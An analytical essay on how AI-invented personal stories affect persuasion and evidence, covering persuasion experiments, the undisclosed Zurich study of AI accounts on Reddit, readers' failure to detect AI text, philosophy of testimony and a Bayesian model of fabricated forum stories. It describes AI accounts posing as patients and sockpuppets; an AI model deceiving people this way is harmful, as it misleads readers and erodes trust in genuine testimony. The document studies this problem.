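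Human persuaders showed a similar pattern in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison because the persuaders chose their own approach. It also doesn't separate the effect of stories from that of the other two techniques.

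The same researchers found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much it changed people's views, almost perfectly when they compared group averages. The number of accurate claims predicted this less well. Listeners could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether the listener felt the persuader had lied.

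That finding suggests that an operator who wants to change opinions would gain more from statistics than from a sad story, even if the statistics are false. But the measure covers only claims that a fact-checker could check, which excludes most of the hospital patient's details, such as the eleven weeks without money. The study therefore does not show how much such details add to an argument that already contains statistics, and the Zurich accounts usually used both.

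Facts also work less well on behaviour than on opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), chatbots that gave information about an issue were among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting people to act, for example by signing a petition. How much people said they had learned correlated strongly with how far their attitudes moved (0.85), but not with what they did (−0.16). Stories might be better at prompting action, but this result does not show that they are.

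In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 266 people discuss controversial topics with an AI or read an AI-written statement about one. Most people's opinions barely moved, while the chatbot's stated position moved much further, towards the person's own. Changes on either side were most likely when the human participants told personal stories. An AI that shifts its position when a user tells a moving story is vulnerable to invented ones, since it cannot check the story any more than a forum reader can.

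None of these experiments tested the same argument with and without an invented personal story. Answering the question requires that comparison, which would not be hard to run with volunteers who are told afterwards that the story was invented.

### Persuasion in the laboratory and in ordinary use

AI now persuades better than skilled people in text conversations, even without invented personal stories. Hackenburg and colleagues had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes. Compared with people who had chatted about a neutral subject, those who talked to AI moved by about 14 points. Elite competitive debaters, four of them former world champions, moved people by 8.3 points, professional charity canvassers by 6.9, and members of the public by 4.7.

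The AI's advantage came from writing more text, faster. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent hours practising against it. Forums remove part of this advantage because people can take their time over a post. But they still have to find that time, and the median comment from the Zurich accounts was 226 words long.

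In a separate test, AI drew larger donations to Save the Children than canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, while a conversation with a canvasser raised them by about 7 pence. In this test, the researchers had instructed the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

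These effects fade. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation study, neither effect was detectable about four and a half months later.

The conversations were also paid, and their purpose was to persuade. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion that occurs in passing during ordinary chatbot use. They built their own chatbot service and paid registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for four weeks to build familiarity and trust. They then assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone,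 whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about one percentage point, with an uncertainty range that includes zero. The single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a fuller three-question scale, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, which was just large enough to detect and about a tenth of the open conversation's effect.

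Velez and colleagues found two reasons for the difference. First, the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. Second, the mentions were weak. The sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words in the covert conversations, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier use gave the chatbot more chances to mention basic income received more than twice as many covert arguments but were no more persuaded. The covert group was also more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it.

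The study does not measure the effect of synthetic personal testimony, because participants knew they were talking to a chatbot and it told no stories about itself. But the shortage of openings hardly applies to an invented person in a forum. Someone who posts an opinion on r/ChangeMyView has provided an opening, and a thread about disability payments is already about the rule. A single forum comment can also be as long as everything the open chatbot said about basic income.

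But most readers of a thread did not start it. They may give each comment only a moment, and a brief mention of an invented patient may persuade them as little as a chatbot's passing remark persuaded the voters. The Zurich team counted deltas from the people who had asked for arguments, so it could not measure the effect on the larger number who only read. If Velez and colleagues are right that exposure limits persuasion, the danger of an invented account depends heavily on where an operator posts it, and it will matter more as a direct reply to someone undecided than as the fortieth comment in a busy thread.

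### Can readers tell?

The Zurich team reported that in four months no user of the forum raised the concern that AI had written its comments. But the forum's Rule 3 restricts such accusations in ordinary threads, so some users may have had doubts and kept them to themselves. Reddit also caught many of the team's 34 accounts without users' help. It had removed some for breaking its terms of service, and 13 were still active when the moderators published their list. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the company afterwards improved its automated tools.

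In six experiments reported in 2023, Jakesch and colleagues asked more than 4,600 people whether self-descriptions for professional, hospitality and dating profiles were written by a person or by AI. The participants could not reliably tell. They tended to take first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human writer. Personal stories often contain both, so an invented patient who mentions a worried sister is likely to seem more human than an AI-written summary of the rules.

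Models have improved since then, and readers have had more practice. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges chatted for five minutes with a human and a model at the same time, then said which was the human. They picked GPT-4.5 over the real human 73% of the time when it had been told to play a particular kind of person, and much less often without that instruction. The Zurich prompt also allowed the model to take on a character.

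The most recent test looked at a more common case than wholesale invention, in which a person writes a draft and AI refines it. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, showed 214 people real posts and AI-rewritten versions. Participants told the two apart with 49% accuracy, about chance, and when unsure they assumed that a human had written the post. AI rewriting alone made no detectable difference to how trustworthy they found a post.

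Knowledge of the subject does not seem to help much either. Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, asked 252 people in Britain whether a doctor or an AI had written answers to questions about diabetes or back pain. Half of them had the condition or lived with someone who did. Half received a short training that used marked-up examples of AI text to show telltale repetition and vague wording. Neither experience nor training made a difference. The AI answers came from GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, and newer models are much better, so the test was probably easier than it would be with a current model.

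Readers in that study judged who had written general advice, not whether an experience had really happened. A reader who has been through a benefits reassessment might still notice when an invented patient gets the procedure wrong, whatever the prose sounds like. Nobody has measured how often this happens. This way of catching invented stories would stop working once an operator gave the model the agency's guidance, which is usually public.

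Spotting AI wording would not tell forum readers what they most need to know, which is whether the events in a story took place. A genuine patient may have used a chatbot to write the comment, and a liar may have written every word without one. This limits detection software as much as it limits human readers. The closest evidence on whether readers can tell comes from one of the prompts that Joos and colleagues tested, which asked the AI to refine a post and add one idea that its author had not included. Readers could not verify the addition, and they rated those posts as more trustworthy and more transparent than posts rewritten with the other prompts.

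## Why is a stranger's story a reason to believe anything?

In a forum where many personal stories are invented, a reader who believes a true one may still not know that it is true. On the main philosophical accounts of testimony, a reader lacks this knowledge if they have heard about the fakes and have no other evidence to rely on. Philosophers disagree about a reader who hasn't heard about the fakes, because they disagree about what makes a stranger's word worth believing.

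Two versions of the hospital comment bring out the differences.

- A real patient who lost eleven weeks of payments writes the comment, in a thread where language models wrote many of the similar stories.
- An operator has a language model invent the patient. Unknown to the operator, the agency really did stop somebody's money because they missed an appointment while in hospital.

A reader of either comment could come to believe that the commenter lost their money and that the rule takes money from people in hospital. If the patient is invented, the first belief is false, so it can't be knowledge. The second belief is true, but it may not be knowledge either.

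### Trust from experience and trust by default

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Miracles* (1748), argued that people trust reports because they have found that reports usually match the facts. Experience has also taught them that this is because most people remember fairly well, tend to tell the truth, and are "sensible to shame, when detected in a falsehood". Philosophers call this position reductionism, because it reduces trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference.

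Hume thought the strength of a belief should depend on past experience. If a hundred past cases point one way and fifty the other, we can expect the more common outcome only with doubt. Someone reading a thread in which one story in three is false is in the same position. Hume advised considering how many witnesses there are, their character, whether they gain from being believed, and whether they hesitate or protest too much. An operator with a language model can invent any number of witnesses who write in a steady tone, appear to have nothing to gain, and cannot be shamed.

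So a careful follower of Hume would believe the real patient, but only weakly. The story needs less support than the miracle reports Hume was attacking, since it only claims that an agency stopped someone's payments. A reader whose experience of forums comes from before AI-fabricated stories will trust forum stories too much, even without reasoning badly.

Thomas Reid, writing in 1764, disagreed with Hume that trust in testimony comes from experience. If it did, it would be weakest in children and grow with age, but the opposite happens. Reid proposed two matching natural dispositions, one to tell the truth and one to believe what others say. He thought that lying goes against our nature and needs a motive, and that even the greatest liars tell about a hundred truths for every lie, so lies weaken the authority of testimony without destroying it. If hearers started out neutral, they would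 find reason to believe hardly anything they are told. On Reid's view, the reader may believe the real patient unless something counts against the story.

This position, non-reductionism, depends on speakers being mostly truthful, because otherwise the hearer's readiness to believe is a poor guide. An operator can run accounts whose every story is false, but readers remain just as ready to believe them. Reid also said that testimony becomes almost irresistible when many witnesses agree, have nothing at stake and could not have colluded. Sockpuppets imitate this situation by making one operator look like many independent witnesses.

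C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge later looked for reasons, independent of experience, to trust what others say, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* classifies both of their arguments this way. Coady argued that if a community's reports did not mostly match the facts, an outsider could never work out what its words meant, so a language that people can learn is a sign that most testimony in it is true. Burge argued that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, and that rational sources generally aim at the truth, so hearers may accept what they understand unless they have a stronger reason not to.

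Neither argument gives the reader of the thread much reason to believe the stories in it. Coady's conclusion could be true of English as a whole even if most of the stories on one page were false. Language models weaken Burge's step from an intelligible sentence to a truthful source, because they can write "I was in hospital that day" in perfect English when nobody was in hospital.

### Checking the speaker

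Elizabeth Fricker called a blanket right to trust strangers "an epistemic charter for the gullible". In *Against Gullibility* (1994), she agreed with Reid's side that nobody can prove from scratch that people generally tell the truth, because the proof would have to rely on other people's word. But she thought hearers do not need that proof, because they only have to judge whether a particular speaker is trustworthy on a particular occasion.

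According to Fricker, a speaker is trustworthy about a statement if they are sincere in making it and competent, meaning that if they sincerely said it, it would be true. The hearer must watch for signs that either condition fails. Much of this happens without conscious thought, and "Well, she seemed perfectly normal" is an adequate defence of a belief. Unless something looks wrong, hearers may also assume that the speaker is sincere and is right about everyday matters, such as their own name, where they work or what they had for breakfast. Whether someone was in hospital surely belongs with these.

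Fricker allowed these assumptions only because nearly all statements that seem sincere are in fact sincere. She pointed out that a community could exist where this was not true. Its language might thrive, but its members would learn much less from one another. A thread full of invented patients is a small community of that kind, so a reader there is no longer entitled to start by assuming that the hospital commenter is sincere.

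Watching for warning signs does not help much either. Fricker relied on tone of voice and manner, and on the premise that there are few "expert dissimulators amongst us". A forum comment has no voice, and in most of the experiments on AI-written text, readers could not tell it from human writing. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes an older form of this objection, in which Fricker's requirement would leave us with far less knowledge than we think we have, because psychologists have found that people are poor at spotting false statements even in ordinary life. That is a serious problem for conversation in general, but for anonymous threads Fricker could accept the result and say that readers seldom learn anything from a stranger's word alone. They can still learn by looking further, for instance by reading the patient's last five years of comments or asking which form the agency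 sent.

### Statements, and people who stand behind them

Jennifer Lackey focuses on the reliability of the statement rather than the speaker's beliefs. Her best-known example is a creationist schoolteacher who teaches evolution accurately because her job requires it. The pupils learn about evolution from someone who does not believe in it. Lackey concludes that a hearer can gain knowledge from a speaker who lacks it, provided the speaker's statement is reliable.

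Lackey also requires the hearer to have some positive reason to believe what is said. In her example, aliens drop a notebook written in what looks like English, which records that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the notebook but no reason to believe it either, since nobody knows whether aliens keep diaries, write fiction or mean the same things by the words. Believing it would be irrational. Until recently, forum readers were much better placed than the finder because they knew that people wrote the comments, but they can now be less sure of this. Still, the real patient's statement is reliable, and a reader who hasn't heard of the fakes has ordinary reasons to take it seriously, so Lackey's requirements are easier to meet here than Fricker's.

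Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman think that treating a story only as evidence leaves out what the speaker does by telling it. A photograph is evidence of what it shows, whether or not anyone meant it to be seen. Someone who tells you something also takes responsibility for its truth and invites you to rely on them. On this "assurance view", the invitation is itself a reason to believe. The listener can ask for an explanation and has a right to complain if the story was a lie. The real patient gives this assurance, and readers of a comment that offers no documents have little else to go on.

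Some defenders of the view add that the speaker must be reliable and that the hearer must have no existing reason for doubt, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. Lackey objects that once those conditions are in place, it is unclear what the assurance adds. She also raises the case of eavesdroppers, who can learn as much as the person addressed although nobody offered them any assurance. Most people who read a thread are closer to eavesdroppers than to the person addressed. Even if someone who posts in public vouches to whoever reads the post, a reader cannot tell from the comment whether a person is vouching for it.

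### A real barn among facades

The reader who has heard nothing about AI stories believes the real patient. The belief is true, the patient is honest, and the reader has no reason for doubt. Many philosophers would still say the reader does not know the story is true, because of a case Alvin Goldman published in 1976.

*Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Problems of Safe Belief* (Cardiff University, 2021) describes a man called Barnaby who looks out of a train window and sees a barn. He doesn't know that the local council has filled the area with barn facades to attract tourists, and that he is looking at one of the few real barns. Most philosophers who study knowledge deny that Barnaby knows he is seeing a barn. A common explanation is that knowledge must be safe, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. If Barnaby had looked up a few seconds later, he would have believed the same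 thing about a facade. The article extends this to deepfake videos, arguing that if enough of them circulate, even true beliefs from genuine videos become unsafe. The same reasoning applies to the thread, because a reader who had looked at the next comment instead would have believed an invented patient just as readily.

A belief can be very likely true without being safe. Pritchard (2026) illustrates this with a lottery ticket in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*. Someone who concludes from the enormous odds against winning that their ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but does not know it, because the belief would have been false if a few balls had fallen differently. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know, because the newspaper takes care to print the right numbers. A reader who trusts the hospital comment only because 99% of the stories in the thread are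 real is like the first ticket holder. Removing most of the fabricated stories from a forum would not by itself turn that reader's belief into knowledge.

There are also good reasons to think that Barnaby does know he is looking at a barn, and that a reader can learn from the real patient's comment. The Cardiff article notes that in several studies, people without philosophical training were more willing than philosophers to say that someone like Barnaby knows. Another argument is that the barn in front of Barnaby is real and could not easily have been a facade. Likewise, the patient would not have written the comment if the eleven weeks had not happened. The mistakes that Barnaby and the reader could easily make are about other barns and other comments. And if nearby fakes can prevent knowledge, we need to say which fakes count as nearby. If a fake anywhere on the internet counts, nobody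 learns anything from strangers online. If only fakes in the same thread count, an operator could give a reader knowledge of the patient's story by deleting some unrelated comments, which sounds absurd.

How much the surrounding fakes matter depends largely on why the reader believes the patient. A reader who believes any fluent comment that begins "this happened to me" would have believed the fakes too, so they matter. They matter much less if the reader believes this patient because of details that an inventor would probably have got wrong, though a model that has the agency's guidance will get few of those details wrong.

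### When knowing about the fakes changes things

Now suppose the moderators announce that AI accounts wrote a third of the stories in the thread. The announcement gives anyone who reads it a defeater, a reason that takes away the justification a belief would otherwise have.

Fricker distinguishes strong evidence against a speaker from evidence that only cancels the right to assume the speaker is trustworthy. If the hospital commenter had posted last week as a surgeon in another country, that would be strong evidence against the comment. The moderators' announcement is not strong evidence against it, since two in three stories are still real, but it means the reader can no longer believe any of them without checking further. How much less confident the reader should be depends on the share of fakes and on how well the comment's contents distinguish real stories from fake ones.

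A defeater can be defeated. If the patient posts the agency's letter, or a welfare adviser whom the reader knows confirms the case, the reader may believe the story again. A defeater can also be false. Even when every story is genuine, a baseless rumour that the thread is full of bots can take away a reader's justification if the reader has good reason to believe it. Some philosophers, including Lackey, also count evidence that a person should have taken into account. On their view, a reader who scrolled past a pinned warning has less justification for believing the stories than one who never had the chance to see it.

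It is less clear how specific the knowledge must be. Most people who use forums know that AI can invent a life story. If that alone were a defeater, no anonymous story online would be a reason to believe anything. It seems more reasonable to require evidence that bears on the particular comment, such as known fakes in the same forum or an organised group with an interest in the same policy.

Non-reductionists hold that we may trust what people tell us by default, but only in ordinary circumstances. In doubtful ones, they ask for evidence. Reductionists ask for evidence in all circumstances. In *Trust and Testimonial Arrogance in the Digital Era*, Prijić-Samaržija (2025) argues that doubtful circumstances have become the norm online, so both camps now give the same advice, which is to ask for evidence.

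Fricker had offered a reason to expect this. Some defenders of default trust say that a hearer may believe a stranger but must watch for signs of deceit. Fricker replied that this obligation is hardly different from an obligation to assess the speaker. The right to trust saves the hearer some effort where fakes are rare, but almost none where they are known to be common.

But Prijić-Samaržija's conclusion is too broad if it covers everything people write online. Someone in the disability thread who says that the agency's phone line opens at eight has no obvious reason to make it up, and anyone can ring and check. Reid's remark that even bad people need a temptation to lie is still a useful guide. Fricker, too, held that some kinds of testimony are far more reliable than others. Readers can still trust the claim about the phone line by default, but not an anonymous, moving and uncheckable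 story about a policy that organised groups are fighting over.

### An invented story that happens to be true

When the patient is invented, the reader's belief that the rule takes money from people in hospital is true only by coincidence. The accounts differ on what is missing.

| Account | What the reader has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hume | A belief that fits past experience of such reports | A link between this report and the facts |
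| Reid, Coady and Burge | Permission to believe until a doubt arises | A source that aims at the truth |
| Fricker | An excusable mistake about the speaker, if the reader stayed alert | Sincerity |
| Lackey | A true belief, with some reason for holding it | A reliable statement |
| Moran and Hinchman | The impression that someone has vouched for the story | A person who has |

None of these philosophers would say that the reader knows what the story claims, even if it happens to be true. Reid thought that without natural trust, people's reports would carry no more weight than their dreams, which may come true but give nobody a reason to believe them. The invented patient's story is like such a dream, except that it is presented as a report. Fricker mentions the would-be liar who tells the truth by accident but sets the case aside as a fluke.

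The coincidence may not be complete, however. Language models learn from human writing that includes real complaints about benefits agencies, so a typical invented patient may resemble typical real ones. If an operator gave a model a charity's case files and asked for a representative patient, the claim that the rule hurts people in hospital would depend on the facts, and on Lackey's account the reader might learn it. Fricker would not call this learning from testimony. She compares it to using a group of creatures as a barometer, noticing that their sounds go along with the weather without treating them as speakers. A reader of the thread, though, thinks a neighbour is speaking, and the belief that this neighbour lost eleven weeks of money would be false even if the case files were accurate.

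In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) finds three common reasons philosophers give for denying that AI systems can give testimony: they have no intention to tell anyone anything, nobody can hold them responsible for a falsehood, and they cannot be trusted in the sense in which a person can betray trust. Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for statements that an AI generates without direct human involvement and that people receive much as they would a human's. On Freiman's definition, a hearer gains knowledge from such a statement if it is also true. Read literally, this means people can gain knowledge from a fabricated story that happens to be true, as long as an AI account composed and posted it without an operator's direct command. The definition therefore needs a further condition, that the statement is not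 true by accident.

Pritchard's position rules out the lucky story. He argues that a trustworthy informant must believe what they say, and that current AI does not believe anything. He adds that its answers, though usually right, could too easily be wrong, so trusting them does not give us knowledge. Not everyone accepts that AI systems lack beliefs, but the problem with the hospital comment does not depend on that, because even an AI system with beliefs and intentions as rich as anyone's would never have been a patient who lost disability payments. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, suggests that philosophers should reason about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, without deciding whether they are. On that approach, the invented patient is treated as a person who is lying.

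It does matter who is accountable for a claim. Freiman discusses an example from Fricker's later work, a recorded voice that announces trains at a station. Fricker calls this "fake testimony", but a passenger who learns that no human is speaking has no reason to stop believing the platform number, because the railway company is accountable for the recording and will get complaints if it is wrong. By contrast, the operator behind the invented patient is to blame for the deception but has never put their own name to the claim, so no one can say which hospital it was, correct the dates or apologise.

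The comment can still be useful to a reader who does not rely on it. Pritchard allows that people can gain knowledge with the help of AI if they have independent support for its claims. A reader curious about the invented patient can look up how the rule treats people in hospital, and so learn something true from the rule itself.

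## How much evidence is left when some of the stories are invented?

A few invented accounts can take away most of a personal story's value as evidence, and rarer kinds of story lose more. If a single campaign might have written every story in a thread, extra stories soon stop adding evidence. Both results follow from Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief on new evidence.

### What one story is worth

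Bayes' rule is simplest with odds. A 20% chance that a claim is true means odds of 1 to 4, and the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Forensic experts often use it to explain what a DNA match is worth. Fenton and Neil (2021) explain in *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence* that it measures the value of evidence because a higher ratio means a larger rise in belief. A ratio of 1 changes nothing, and a ratio below 1 counts against the claim.

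Consider the claim that the reassessment rule regularly costs people money because they were in hospital. Suppose, for illustration, that a genuine commenter in the thread tells a story like the hospital patient's with probability 0.10 if the claim is true and 0.02 if it is false. The second figure is above zero because offices make occasional mistakes under any rule, and some people misremember or lie. The likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.02 = 5, so one such story from a genuine commenter should move a reader from odds of 1 to 4 (20%) to 5 to 4 (56%).

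Now let a share f of the commenters be synthetic accounts that always tell this story, whatever the truth. The next commenter tells it either because the account is synthetic, which has probability f, or because the account is genuine and has such a story to tell. The likelihood ratio becomes:

likelihood ratio = [f + (1 − f) × 0.10] ÷ [f + (1 − f) × 0.02]

If f is 5%, the top is 0.05 + 0.095 = 0.145 and the bottom is 0.05 + 0.019 = 0.069, which gives 2.10.

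| Synthetic share of commenters (f) | Likelihood ratio of one story | Belief after one story, starting from 20% | Share of these stories that are fake if the claim is true | Share that are fake if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.00 | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 3.66 | 48% | 9% | 34% |
| 5% | 2.10 | 34% | 34% | 72% |
| 20% | 1.30 | 24% | 71% | 93% |

The ratio falls so fast because synthetic accounts always tell the story and genuine commenters seldom do. When 5% of commenters are synthetic, they write about a third of the stories if the claim is true and nearly three quarters if it is false. If moderators announce that AI wrote a third of the stories in a thread, as few as one commenter in a hundred may be synthetic.

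Each commenter who tells no such story is slight evidence against the claim, because a genuine commenter tells none with probability 0.98 if the claim is false and 0.90 if it is true. Synthetic accounts do not weaken this evidence, because they always tell a story. It takes about 19 commenters without a story to cancel out one story in a thread without fakes, but only about three when a fifth of the commenters are synthetic.

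### Why rare stories lose the most

Write a for the chance that a genuine commenter tells the story if the claim is true, b for the chance if it is false, and r for the number of synthetic accounts per genuine commenter, which is f ÷ (1 − f). The formula then becomes:

likelihood ratio = (a + r) ÷ (b + r)

A story is worthless as evidence when the ratio is 1, and the ratio exceeds 1 by (a − b) ÷ (b + r). Synthetic accounts halve this excess when r equals b, meaning there are as many of them as there are genuine commenters who would tell the story even if the claim were false. In the example, two synthetic accounts for every hundred genuine commenters lower the ratio from 5 to 3, so the excess falls from 4 to 2.

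A rare story has a small b, so very few fakes are enough to swamp it. Suppose genuine commenters tell some story with probability 0.01 if a claim is true and 0.002 if it is false. Its likelihood ratio is 5 without fakes but falls to 1.66 if 1% of commenters are synthetic. A common story, with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.10, also has a ratio of 5 without fakes, but the same share of synthetic commenters only reduces it to 4.63. This matters for forums because people learn about common problems from many other sources, while an unusual one may first come to light when somebody describes it.

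Forensic scientists met the same difficulty with DNA. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken, in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA*, showed that even a small chance of a laboratory reporting a false match can greatly weaken a match as evidence. If a stranger's DNA would match by coincidence once in a billion cases, but the laboratory reports a false match once in a thousand, the likelihood ratio is about a thousand. The rarity of the profile hardly matters, because laboratory errors would cause almost all misleading matches.

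### Why more stories may not help

Many stories together can be strong evidence even when each one is weak. At a synthetic share of 20%, each story has a likelihood ratio of only 1.30, but the ratios of twenty stories multiply to about 180, ignoring the silent commenters. Multiplying them is valid only if the stories are independent, meaning that one being fake doesn't make the others more likely to be fake. They aren't independent if one person runs all twenty accounts.

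Let p be the chance, before anyone reads the thread, that a single campaign will produce the whole set of stories whatever the truth. Let A be the chance that genuine commenters would produce such a set if the claim is true, and B the chance if it is false. For the set as a whole:

combined ratio = [p + (1 − p) × A] ÷ [p + (1 − p) × B]

The combined ratio cannot exceed 1/p, however many stories there are. Its numerator is a probability, so it is at most 1, and its denominator is at least p because the campaign produces its stories even when the claim is false.

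Suppose that 400 people comment in a thread and at least twenty tell the hospital story. If all 400 are genuine, about 40 should tell it if the claim is true and about eight if it is false. Twenty or more stories would then be almost certain if the claim is true, but would appear in only about one in 4,700 threads if it is false, so the combined ratio would be well over 4,000. Someone who had given the claim a 1% chance should now give it 98%. But if there is a 10% chance that one campaign wrote the stories, the ratio is 9.98, just under the ceiling of 10, and the same reader should end up at only 9%. Another two hundred stories could not raise the ratio above 10 and could lower it, because genuine commenters would produce far fewer than 220 even if the claim were true.

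The stories are evidence of a campaign as well as evidence for the claim. A reader who began by giving the claim a 20% chance of being true and a campaign a 10% chance of existing should raise those to 71% and 36%.

The ratio approaches the ceiling only when a true claim would almost certainly produce that many honest stories. If the same twenty stories appear in a thread with only forty commenters, where about four would be normal, a campaign is by far the most likely explanation, and the stories provide almost no evidence about the rule. That conclusion depends on the 10% figure, which would be too low if a thread about disability payments attracted many people who really have lost them.

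Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated the same effect in police identity parades. They took error rates from eyewitness experiments and assumed that 1% of parades are biased, meaning that witnesses pick out the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can then raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence than three. Witnesses in a fair parade miss a guilty suspect about half the time, so a long unanimous run suggests that the parade is biased. Gunn and colleagues see the same insight in the ancient Jewish rule that a court had to acquit a defendant whom all its judges found guilty of a capital crime.

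A separate source raises the ceiling. If twenty stories appear in the forum and a local advice centre reports a run of similar cases, and each source has an independent 10% chance of being a campaign's work, the ceiling for the two together is 100. The gain disappears if the same operator could have supplied both, for instance by sending invented clients to the centre's online form. Keeping synthetic accounts out, for example by requiring proof that a person is behind each one, helps by lowering f or p.

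### Campaigners who react to the truth, and readers who don't know f

The example assumes that every synthetic account tells the hospital story. Operators with several causes divide their accounts among those causes. If 5% of accounts are synthetic and only one in ten of those tells the hospital story, the ratio is 4.17 instead of 2.10.

It also assumes that f is the same whether the claim is true or false, but a campaigner has more use for invented patients when real ones are hard to find. If 5% of commenters are synthetic when the claim is false and none are when it is true, the ratio for one story falls to 1.45. If the share when the claim is false rises above about 8%, the ratio drops below 1, and the hospital story becomes evidence *against* the claim. A charity might instead invent extra patients only when it knows the problem is real. A 5% synthetic share would then raise the ratio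 to 7.25, but readers could use that fact only if they knew the charity's habits. For a whole set of stories, the ceiling on the ratio becomes 1 divided by the chance of a campaign if the claim is false. If that chance is 30%, the ceiling is 3.3, however rare campaigns are when the claim is true.

The value of f probably varies with the subject. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, argues that fakes threaten knowledge when convincing, relevant ones are prone to appear, which depends on who is able and motivated to make them. Many people would gain from a fake video of a politician using a slur, but hardly anyone would gain from one of a politician uttering a platitude. So a reader might reasonably put f close to zero for stories about finding a good plumber and much higher for stories about the reassessment rule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar point about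 its own model of political recordings, which treats the synthetic share as fixed although campaigns choose it. In that model, with a weak detector screening the recordings, credibility falls to 97% when one in ten is synthetic and 88% when three in ten are. The hospital thread loses far more credibility because it has no screening and the fakes all tell the disputed story.

Nobody in the thread knows the synthetic share f. This does little harm with a single story, because the reader can use an average. Someone who thinks zero and 10% equally likely should use 5%. The problem is worse with many stories. Suppose 10% of commenters in a very large thread tell the hospital story. A reader would see this if the claim were true and every account genuine, but also if the claim were false and about 8% of the accounts were synthetic. More stories in the same proportion cannot separate these explanations,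 so the reader has to rely on how plausible each one seemed beforehand.

*A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (Palonen, 2016) reaches a more hopeful result for a reader who has to learn how reliable witnesses are from the testimony itself. If a great many witnesses report a common event and one reports an uncommon event, the probability that the uncommon event happened approaches 50%. The many matching reports suggest that witnesses are seldom wrong, which makes the single uncommon report more credible. After three reports of the uncommon event have proved false, the next one still has about a 20% probability of being true.

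Palonen assumes that witnesses are as likely to be wrong about the common event as about the uncommon one. An operator can violate that assumption by having accounts post accurate comments about bus times and opening hours for months and then lie about the reassessment rule. Palonen also credits the philosopher John Earman with the point that the relevant probability is the chance of a witness telling this particular story falsely, which may be much smaller than the chance of a witness being wrong in general. This makes an honest witness's story more credible, because honest mistakes vary and would rarely produce exactly the case that an argument depends on, but it doesn't make a story more credible when the account was created to tell it.

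Many readers may not allow for fakes. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that people form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, even though many people now write with AI. If f is really 20% but a reader treats it as zero, two hospital stories will raise the reader's belief from 20% to 86%, when they justify raising it only to 30%.

### Fallis's argument about deepfakes

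Philosophers have also debated a similar loss of evidence in video. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, Don Fallis (2020) argued that deepfakes, realistic videos made with machine learning, reduce how much information videos carry. He used Brian Skyrms's account of information, on which a signal carries information about an event if the signal is more probable when the event happened than when it did not. The larger this likelihood ratio, the more information the signal carries.

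Fallis compares fabricated videos to harmless king snakes, whose colouring resembles that of venomous coral snakes. Where both snakes live, the colouring is weaker evidence of venom than it would be if only coral snakes had it, even though coral snakes have not changed. In the same way, a genuine video of a politician taking a bribe becomes weaker evidence once people can easily fake one.

*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares and Artiga, 2022) illustrates the loss of evidence with a video of a politician committing a crime. Before deepfakes, there was a 90% chance that what the video showed was true, and afterwards the chance is 50%. The odds fall from 9 to 1 to even. If the viewer's opinion of the politician before watching was the same in both cases, the video's likelihood ratio must have fallen to a ninth of what it was.

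The argument also applies to text, except that a written story was always easy to invent and so was weaker evidence than video to begin with. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) noted that people trust video partly because it is slow and expensive to fake, unlike a spoken statement. Language models still weaken written stories as evidence, because they remove the limit on how many stories one liar can keep up. This makes a story more probable when the claim is false, as f does in the example. The philosopher Matthew Carlson has noted that one could make a case for classing AI-written text as a kind of deepfake too.

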